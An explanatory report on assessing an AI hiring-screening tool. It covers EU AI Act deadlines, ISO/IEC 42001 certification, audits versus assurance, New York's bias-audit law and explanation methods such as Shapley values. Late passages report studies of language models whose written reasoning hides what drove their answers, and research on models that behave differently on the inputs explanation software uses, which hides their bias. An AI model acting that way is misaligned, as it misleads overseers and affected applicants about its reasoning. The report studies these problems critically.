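The rules for high-risk systems in the eight areas were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. It moved the dates:

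| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| The eight areas in Annex III, including hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The preamble to the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and systems for conformity assessment. The screening tool's vendor can therefore sell it in France today without completing any of the steps described above, although discrimination and data protection law already apply.

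The Omnibus also lets employers that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, as providers already could, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. This should make it easier for an assessor to compare how a system treats different ethnic groups. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component too, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count as one. As a result, fewer products will need an outside check of their AI.

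It amended Article 43 as well, so vendors should check the consolidated text before they choose a procedure.

### General-purpose models

The vendor may have built its tool on a *general-purpose model*, which can do many kinds of task, such as a large language model. The tool must still meet the high-risk rules, but the company that made the model follows different ones. That company must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties don't require a conformity assessment or a CE marking.

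These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' cooperation, has no comparable powers. But companies don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so the Commission can't do what the FAA does for aircraft equipment.

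Companies can show how they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Parliament's researchers, the Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but the code carries no presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires a company to assign four responsibilities for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance here is a role that the company itself must allocate and fund, unlike the open-ended inquiry that CDEI called "risk assurance".

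### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

A vendor that wants something to show customers before December 2027 can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The standard covers an *AI management system*, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. A certifier would check that the screening tool's vendor has a procedure for assessing risks, that staff follow it, and that managers review the results and correct mistakes.

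The certifier does not measure the tool. Suppose the vendor's procedure requires a bias test before each release, but lets a manager approve the release after considering the result. If the test finds that women pass at 75% of the men's rate, and the manager approves the release and records the reasons, the vendor has followed its procedure. It could keep its certificate, even though many employers would refuse to buy the tool if they saw the test result. A buyer should also read the certificate's scope, which may cover only some of the vendor's departments or products.

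The certificate still has some value, because a vendor that tests every release and keeps records is more likely to discover a fault than one that does neither. But like AI Verify's process checks, the certificate is only indirect evidence about the tool.

The certificate also depends on the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. Accreditation bodies then check the certifiers. In about September 2025, UKAS reported that a first group of seven certifiers, including BSI and LRQA, was close to accreditation, with 12 more in a second group. Its staff were observing certifiers at work in the UK, the United States, China and India. Even with accreditation, only the vendor examines the tool itself, because UKAS examines the certifier and the certifier examines the vendor's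 procedures.

The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the standard for Article 17. In a February 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman, it cited fundamental differences between the system the ISO standard describes and the one Article 17 requires, both in their aims and in what they mean by "risk". The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with harm to people. The ISO standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation usually considers in relation to its own objectives. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects an applicant who never finds out, the applicant misses out on a job, but the vendor's business may suffer no harm. The ISO standard does ask organisations to assess effects on individuals, so the difference is one of emphasis, but it was large enough for the Commission to want a European standard.

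### Whether standards can settle questions of rights

Harmonised standards began as a way to settle technical details for products. The AI Act uses them to help protect people from discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee drafting the AI standards. The group wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and consultants to disclose their clients. It argued that the public should be able to see who drafts harmonised standards because the EU's highest court has ruled that they form part of EU law.

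The Commission replied that the work needs technical experts and that companies are the main users of the standards. Seven of its officials are registered as observers, and it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and can refuse to cite a bad standard. Trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses also take part with EU funding. According to a questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the Commission holds no official figures and cannot see who employs the experts. The campaigners did not have access to a full list of affiliations either, and publishing one would help to settle the argument.

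In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of November 25, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make the drafting more open.

Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce the tests. A standard could meet these criteria by requiring that women pass at no less than 80% of the men's rate, but then a technical committee, even a perfectly balanced one, would have decided how much unequal treatment is acceptable across the EU. If the standard instead required each vendor to choose and justify a figure, the decision would return to the vendor.

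EU discrimination law avoids setting such a figure. If an employer's practice puts one group at a disadvantage, a court asks whether the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The answer depends on the job. A strength test might be lawful for warehouse workers who load lorries but not for accountants at the same warehouse, so no single pass rate could give the right answer for both.

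The standards-makers can reasonably reply that courts act slowly and only after somebody has sued. CEN-CENELEC argues that standards create legal certainty and turn regulation into practices engineers can use. A standard can require every vendor to look for differences between groups and keep the results, so that an applicant who sues has some evidence. The consumer group ANEC helped write EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents as a stronger safeguard against unfair AI.

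Standards can therefore specify how vendors look for discrimination and what records they keep, but they are a poor way to decide how much disadvantage is lawful. The Act does not require them to do so. The presumption of conformity covers only the Act's own requirements. Discrimination law still applies, so a rejected applicant can sue an employer even if its tool carries the CE marking.

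## How an audit differs from assurance

A New York City employer that lets the screening tool reject applicants must first have an independent auditor test it for bias. From December 2027, a vendor that sells the tool in France must first complete a conformity assessment. A board anywhere could also choose to hire an accountant or engineer for an assurance engagement, to find out whether a particular statement about the tool is true. Official and academic sources disagree about the boundaries between these exercises.

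### Where the sources draw the line

NTIA defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance, process or both against transparent criteria. It acknowledges that companies can audit themselves, but reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations. It treats an audit as one tool of assurance, and as broader than a conformity assessment. An auditor might only check a vendor's claim that its AI system makes few errors, or might assess whether the system is trustworthy regardless of what the vendor claims.

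Conversely, the international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000, defines an audit as one of the activities that can make up a conformity assessment, alongside testing and inspection. The British government lists bias audits, compliance audits and conformity assessment as separate assurance techniques. CDEI once classed bias audits as open-ended inquiries, which would not need the criteria that NTIA expects.

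Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two differently in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. An audit, as they define it, examines a system's outcomes, usually after launch, to find faults. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life and helps them improve it. An auditor would measure the screening tool's pass rates, while an assurance professional would also ask who decided to build it and whether any recruiter wanted it. The researchers chose "assurance" partly because "audit" sounds punitive, and they acknowledge that others use "audit" for much of what they call assurance.

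Under NTIA's definition, an auditor can already examine process, and one who checks a vendor against ISO/IEC 42001 looks almost entirely at process. Distinguishing audits from assurance by what they examine is therefore a proposal about how to use the words, and a buyer can't assume that an "audit" covers only outcomes.

### The comparison with accounting

Kim and colleagues say they borrowed the distinction from business accounting. In their account, an audit checks a company's records and assurance examines the processes that produced them. Under the IAASB's framework, however, an audit of a company's accounts is one kind of assurance engagement, and the best known. Financial auditors also study processes, such as the rules on who may approve a payment, because weak controls make errors in the accounts more likely.

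The difference in timing doesn't match accounting either, since an accountant's assurance report usually looks back over a fixed period, as an audit does. The difference in purpose matches least, because the IAASB treats helping a client improve as consulting. Assessors who give such help can end up judging the results of their own advice. The framework of Kim and colleagues creates this risk, because each engagement ends with recommendations and the next one checks whether the organisation followed them. Two of the experts they interviewed wanted assessors and organisations to work together even more closely.

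Early advice may well help a firm more than a late verdict, but it is weaker evidence for outsiders, who need to know that the examiner has no stake in the result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) combines "assurance" and "audit" in its title, which is closer to the accountants' usage. NTIA, the British government, the accountants and Kim and colleagues at least agree that assurance is the wider category and that an audit can be part of it.

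### Levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance by how much work supports the conclusion. Suppose the firm publicly reports that women pass the screening at 82% of the men's rate. For limited assurance, a practitioner might interview the staff, compare the figure with last year's and check the arithmetic.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would also go back to the original records. They would check that no applications were missing, confirm which version of the tool made the decisions and recalculate the ratio. An audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, and accountants call an engagement that gives only limited assurance a review.

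Neither level of assurance describes the quality of the tool. A firm could get reasonable assurance for the statement that women pass at 60% of the men's rate, which would be strong evidence that the tool's results are bad.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues (January 2026), proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could tell from the level whether an auditor had spent two weeks on one model or had monitored the company's work all year. Like the accountants' levels, the scale grades the audit rather than the company, so a company could be audited at the top level and still receive a damning report. Auditors would need deep, secure access to the company's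 unpublished information. Getting that access is the harder problem, as the UK's AI Security Institute found in autumn 2026.

### A framework for assurance and its first trials

Kim and colleagues have turned their idea of assurance into a procedure. The assessor starts by identifying the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities the system affects. A *responsibility matrix* sets out how far each role should be involved at each stage, from the first case for building the system to monitoring after launch. The assessor uses it to decide what to ask each person. A recruiter, for example, would be asked more about using the screening tool than about its statistics.

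The assessor then interviews these people and collects the data, code, models and documents. The next step is the *maturity matrix*, a table that describes four grades for each topic: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. Each topic gets one grade for process and another for outcome. One topic is whether the system suits the way the organisation works. On this topic, a tool for sifting job applications would be lagging on process if the vendor's team never looked at how recruiters sift them today, and lagging on outcome if the old way was better in every relevant respect.

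Finally, the assessor writes a report with one of four overall verdicts:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to evaluate the system.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The verdict on access is a good idea because it stops a company from hiding its records and then claiming a pass because nothing was found. The other verdicts depend on a baseline that the researchers drew from earlier literature and their own experience, since no agreed standard exists. They also give every topic equal weight, although a rejected applicant might care far more about unrepresentative data than about how well the tool fits office routine.

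The team tried the procedure on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private firm's retired tool for tagging business documents. From interviews with four people who had worked on it, the researchers learned that managers had pushed for the project to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for".

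The other system, which helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people, including three end-users. One end-user wanted to know how the model would affect people seeking housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the model, so some knowledge had left with earlier staff.

Both cases show that interviews can reveal faults that a test of the finished model would miss, because a tagging tool could label every document correctly and still be useless to its intended users.

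The two cases show much less about whether the procedure works reliably. The researchers applied it themselves, and they used the first case to help write the maturity matrix, so only the housing system tested it on new material. They collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so the half of the method that concerns outcomes remains largely untested. They interviewed nobody in need of housing and did not compare the procedure with a simpler approach, such as asking employees what had gone wrong. They also did not have separate assessors grade the same system, so it is unknown whether the criteria are reliable in the IAASB's sense, meaning that two assessors would reach the same verdict.

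Six experts also assessed the procedure after a ten-minute presentation. Three had worked in financial services, two in the car industry and one at a non-profit, and the researchers found them through their own contacts and referrals. Most thought the procedure was complete and easy to learn, but one found it too high-level, and another warned that mistakes in a high-risk case could be "quite severe". None of the six had used the procedure, so their views are informed predictions. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, which suggests that a voluntary scheme would struggle to find clients. The research had funding linked to NIST and to PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance.

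### What New York's compulsory audits produced

New York City has required audits of hiring tools since July 2023, under a law that the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the first of its kind in the nation. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess.

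The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most selected group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because one selection can noticeably change a small group's ratio. In the city's worked example, the imaginary tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting an eighth would have raised it to 0.90.

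The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men complies by publishing that figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. Because the auditor reports calculations and need not draw a conclusion from them, accountants would probably call this work "agreed-upon procedures", which they do not count as assurance. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

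Employers also decide whether the law covers them. It applies if the tool's output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. A firm that gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, and a recruiter's rating and a skills test 30% each, needs an audit. If the firm instead gives the score and the recruiter's rating 40% each, it needs no audit unless the score can overrule the recruiter.

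**Few published audits.** In autumn 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because they might have used no such tool, decided that the law did not cover theirs, or sent notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer's silence is lawful. Of 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample leaned towards firms that recruit Cornell University graduates, so other employers, such as warehouses, may behave differently.

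Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, where US agencies generally begin to suspect discrimination. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues point out that this could be rational, since fines under the law are at most $547,500 a year and a bad ratio could help someone win a more expensive discrimination case. The interviews are a good reason to distrust the average of the published audits, though they don't show how many audits went unpublished.

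*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024 and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts Wright and colleagues less than it seems to, because they counted ratios rather than audits. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, so even if only 2% of ratios were low, and these were distributed at random, about half the reports would contain at least one.

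In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or ethnicity was unknown. Among the 400 women and 600 men who applied for warehouse jobs, the pass rates were 30% and 40%, a ratio of 0.75. Suppose another 200 applicants, of unknown sex, were all women. The ratio would be 0.5 if none of them passed and 1.33 if they all did. Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, 28% were below 0.8.

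Some audits contained little information about the employer that published them. The rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Where real data were scarce, some auditors used invented data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. One auditor gave tools "passes" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no audit in which it reported a failure.

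The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. The agency checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including a plan to interview employers and see their tools demonstrated.

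Enforcement may now improve because the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money, more staff and a research division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More inspectors could find missing audits, but they could do little about employers that lawfully place themselves outside the definition. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees, uses the same definition.

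The city's law also relies on other laws to deal with a bad result. One is the federal protection against employment practices that put one group at an unfair disadvantage. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces this protection, warns that the Trump administration is attacking it. If the protection weakens, a New York applicant may be able to read that a tool disadvantages people like them but have fewer ways to act on it.

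### Independence when the client pays

New York disqualifies auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a significant financial interest in either. Kim and colleagues define "third party" more loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so the vendor's own internal audit department could qualify.

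Even under New York's test, the client still pays the auditor. An auditor who owns no shares in the client may still want next year's contract, which the annual audit requirement makes valuable. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 audit reports with versions for both 2023 and 2024, and almost all had the same auditor in both years. This could mean that the clients were satisfied with good work, or that the auditors avoided upsetting them.

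NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) describes two models for stricter rules on auditor independence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to have annual audits by organisations with no conflicts of interest, and takes account of other services the auditor sold to the platform in the previous 12 months. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts the consulting that a company's financial auditor may sell to it. Both would discourage an auditor from repairing the screening tool and then certifying the repair. But some who advised NTIA warned that auditors can meet every formal test and still be "captured" by whoever pays them.

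A more thorough remedy is to stop the client from choosing and paying the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. An AI audit also involves more judgement than measuring emissions. The experiment is still much stronger evidence than a code of ethics. A city could copy the scheme by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

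Strict independence rules would exclude many of the few people qualified to audit AI, because they already work for the industry. In its *Recommendations* (2024), NTIA therefore asks auditors to disclose their methods and their criteria for independence, so that others can check their work. It also proposes a national register of audits. If the register listed each audit when the client commissioned it, it would deal with New York's missing reports, because the public could see which firms had kept an audit secret. NTIA adds that independent audits do not replace inspection by regulators.

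For the screening tool, the three exercises would look like this:

| | Audit | Conformity assessment | Assurance engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Bias audit under New York City's law | Internal control under the EU's AI Act | Engagement for the firm's board under the accountants' framework |
| What it asks | At what rate does the tool select each sex and ethnic group? | Does the tool meet the Act's requirements? | Is a stated claim true, such as that women passed at no less than 80% of the men's rate from January to June? |
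| When | Within the year before use, then annually | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | When the board requests it, usually after the period in question |
| By whom | An independent auditor | The vendor | An independent practitioner |
| Result | A public table of rates and ratios, with no pass mark | A yes or no, with a signed declaration and CE marking if yes | A written conclusion with limited or reasonable assurance |

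## Explainability: what counts as evidence

New York's bias audits show how often a hiring tool selects women and men, but a rejected applicant usually wants to know why it rejected her. Anyone can write a plausible reason, so a regulator needs a way to tell whether the explanation is any good.

An assessor can measure at least three things. *Faithfulness* is whether an explanation matches what drove the model's output. *Usefulness* is whether the person who receives the explanation can use it for tasks such as spotting a mistake or deciding whether to appeal. *Completeness of documentation* is whether the vendor has recorded what the system is for, how it works and how to interpret its results.

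Suppose the screening tool rejected an applicant because of an 18-month gap in her employment, and the firm told her that she lacked experience. The explanation would be false, even if she understood it easily and the vendor's files were in perfect order. She could spend a year gaining experience and then be rejected again because of the gap. A printout of every weight in a neural network would describe the model exactly, but she couldn't learn from it why she was rejected.

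### What the official documents require

EASA's 2024 guidance separates explanations by audience. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need detail about the model to connect its inputs to its outputs, find any remaining bias and look for unintended behaviour. EASA expects the developer to list these people, state what each needs to know and document the methods for providing it. The system should also indicate the level of confidence in each output.

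Investigators also need recordings, which should start automatically and let them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. On an aircraft, the memory that holds the recordings has to survive a crash. The recordings are good evidence of what the system did, but not always of why it did it.

Pilots and air traffic controllers need a much shorter explanation that helps them judge whether the system's decision is appropriate, for example by giving its goal, its data sources or the weight of each factor. If a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because this changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, a full explanation may have to wait until afterwards.

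EASA also wants the developer to ensure that explanations for these users are valid. The guidance suggests ways to make an explanation clear, relevant and timely, but it covers validity in a single sentence and gives no method for showing it. A developer could therefore test explanations on pilots in a simulator and still not know how to prove that the explanations were true.

NIST's researchers treat truth as a separate matter. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these principles:

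- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience understands them.
- *Explanation accuracy*: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

A well-written but false explanation could satisfy the first two. Explanation accuracy also differs from decision accuracy, because the tool might correctly reject an unqualified applicant but give the wrong reason, or wrongly reject a qualified one and give the true reason.

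Phillips and colleagues review several ways to test an explanation. To test whether it is meaningful, researchers can show people an input and an explanation, then ask them to predict what the model would do if the input changed. In one experiment, people predicted a model's output better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the extra detail overloaded them. To test accuracy, researchers can remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. If it hardly changes, the explanation is suspect. Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on testing knowledge limits.

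The international specification on explainability, TS 6254, is more permissive because it lets an explanation express either a *rationale* or a *justification* (ISO/IEC, 2025). A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it influenced the system. If one year of experience would be reason enough to reject the applicant, the firm could offer this as a justification even though the tool rejected her for the gap.

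The specification also allows explanations for end users to be less faithful to a system's inner workings if that makes them easier to understand. This is reasonable if the applicant only wants to know what to improve, but she needs the rationale if she is deciding whether to sue for discrimination.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers the information a vendor gives the employer, while Article 86 lets an applicant ask the employer for clear and meaningful explanations of the tool's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 applies to decisions that significantly affect people in ways they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025) add in *Explain Yourself* that EU and UK data protection law also gives people a right to an explanation of automated or partly automated decisions that significantly affect them.

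A false account of the main elements would presumably breach Article 86, but the article contains no test for discovering one. The four sources compare as follows:

| Source | Faithfulness to the model | Usefulness to a person | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Requires validity but names no test | Requires clear, relevant and timely explanations, with advice on each | Requires recordings and a record of the methods |
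| Phillips and colleagues | Own principle, with experimental tests | Own principle, with tests on people | Accept it as one kind of explanation |
| ISO/IEC | Optional, since a justification is enough | Depends on what the audience wants to do | Leaves transparency outside its scope |
| AI Act | No explicit test | Requires "clear and meaningful" explanations but names no test | Requires technical documentation and instructions for use |

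Documentation is the easiest of the three to check, and it is the main thing the AI Act requires to be checked for the screening tool. The vendor does this itself, through internal control. The principles from NIST's researchers go furthest on faithfulness, but they are voluntary.

### A score divided between two features

Software often explains a model's output by *feature attribution*, which estimates how much each input contributed to that output. AI Verify's technical test of explainability produces this kind of result. One popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper on dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game.

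Suppose a simplified screening tool looks only at an applicant's years of experience and whether she has a long gap in her employment. It gives these scores out of 100, and the pass mark is 55:

| | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Gap | 30 | 50 | 70 |

An applicant with one year of experience and a gap scores 30 and fails. To explain her score, the software has to compare her with someone, say a typical applicant with five years of experience, no gap and a score of 70. It must then divide the difference of −40 between experience and the gap.

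It starts with the typical applicant and changes one feature at a time to match the rejected one. The effect of each change depends on the order, so the software tries both orders and takes the average:

| Order of changes | Effect of experience | Effect of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, then gap | 60 − 70 = −10 | 30 − 60 = −30 |
| Gap, then experience | 30 − 50 = −20 | 50 − 70 = −20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −15 | −25 |

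The gap is therefore the larger factor, and the two values add up to −40. In general, let v(S) be the score when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the others have the typical values. With two features, the Shapley value of feature i, where j is the other feature, is:

φᵢ = ½[v({i}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({i, j}) − v({j})]

With more features, the method averages over every possible order of them. Twenty features make more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. For models built from decision trees, a faster method can calculate them exactly.

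Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Features that always have the same effect must get equal shares, and a feature with no effect must get nothing. If two games are added together, each feature's share in the combined game must equal the sum of its shares in the two games.

This theorem can make the result look more certain than it is, because it applies only after someone has chosen what to compare the applicant with. Suppose the firm compares her with a strong applicant who has ten years of experience, no gap and a score of 90. Replacing the strong applicant's experience with hers lowers the score by 30 if it is done before the gap is changed, and by 40 if it is done after. Experience now gets the average, −35, while the gap still gets −25.

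Experience is now the main factor, although the tool, the applicant and her score are the same. Both calculations are correct. A firm that would rather not mention employment gaps could choose the second comparison and truthfully report that experience mattered most. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows the same effect with a model that multiplies two numbers, argues that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

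The Shapley values show how much each feature lowered the applicant's score relative to a particular person, but not what would have changed the decision. The table of scores shows that she would have scored 60 and passed without the gap, but would have scored 50 and failed with the gap and five years of experience. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, and it is probably more useful to her than either set of Shapley values.

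Neither kind of explanation shows whether people with employment gaps are worse at warehouse work, whether the tool disadvantages carers, or whether 55 is a sensible pass mark. Answering those questions requires other evidence.

Another difficulty is that the features in real tools are related. If a tool uses age and experience, the software may combine values from two applicants and have the model score a 19-year-old with 20 years of experience. The score for this impossible person then affects the explanation for a real one. The software can instead average over people who resemble the applicant in the features it holds fixed, but this gives different Shapley values unless the features are independent.

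A dishonest vendor could exploit the artificial, slightly altered inputs that explanation software tends to use. Phillips and colleagues describe research in which a model gives its usual, biased answers on real data but different answers on these inputs, so the explanations hide the bias. Volkswagen similarly used software to hide its cars' emissions in laboratory tests.

### Six methods and one prediction

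If a vendor shows a regulator an attribution, the regulator might reasonably ask whether another method would have given the same reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested this with six popular methods on several types of model, using data on criminal defendants and loan applicants as well as news articles and photographs. For each prediction, they compared the methods in pairs, checking whether both picked the same top features, put them in the same order and agreed on whether each feature raised or lowered the result.

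The methods often disagreed. One neural network used seven features to predict whether defendants would get a high risk score. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of feature importance were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their 11 top-ranked words in the same position.

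Some methods did agree. On photographs, two methods that score whole regions of an image had a rank correlation of about 0.90, while two that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001, which means almost no agreement.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 of them had often encountered such disagreements. One had seen two conflicting explanations, one in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal and one in which the same bankruptcy counted against refusal. In a separate online study, participants were asked to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

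These samples of people were small, and disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. Some methods measure how the score responds to a tiny change in a feature, while others divide the score's difference from a reference case among the features, so they can give different answers that are both correct. But because methods can disagree, a list of "top three reasons" is poor evidence by itself. A vendor could try six methods and submit the most flattering list. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the method and the reference case in advance.

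Later researchers have tried to determine which explanation methods are reliable and to reduce the disagreement between them. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulations to check whether methods attribute a prediction correctly, and examines how the choice of baseline leads people to misread the results. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more often. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree on a wrong explanation. Agreement is also weaker evidence that explanations are faithful when the model was trained to produce it.

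### Reasons written by a language model

A screening tool that uses a language model can write out its reasoning before giving a decision. Recruiters may take this text for a record of how the model decided, but it may instead be what ISO/IEC calls a justification. Researchers can test it by changing something in the question, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the written reasoning mentions what they changed.

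Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether X was greater than Y and, separately, whether Y was greater than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. They found this rationalisation in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and in 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

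Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did badly in one study and extremely well in the other. The studies measured different things, since Chen and colleagues counted only cases where a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs of questions. A vendor that quotes a single rate of "faithful reasoning" leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know. Developers have also replaced all of these models, so the rates are a poor guide to tools on sale today.

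An assessor can run the same kind of test on the tool itself. They could submit the same CV with and without an employment gap, several times each because a language model's answers can vary. If the gap regularly turns a pass into a rejection, and the written reasons mention only experience, the reasons are unfaithful.

### Whether documents and user tests are enough

Some people would reply that regulators don't need to see inside a model, because good documentation and tests on users provide enough evidence. Regulators don't inspect how a recruiter's mind works either. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on human decisions and concluded that people's explanations of their own judgements are "largely unreliable". A recruiter who sincerely blames a lack of experience may really have disliked the gap. Requiring software's explanations to be perfectly faithful would therefore hold it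 to a standard that the people it replaces do not meet.

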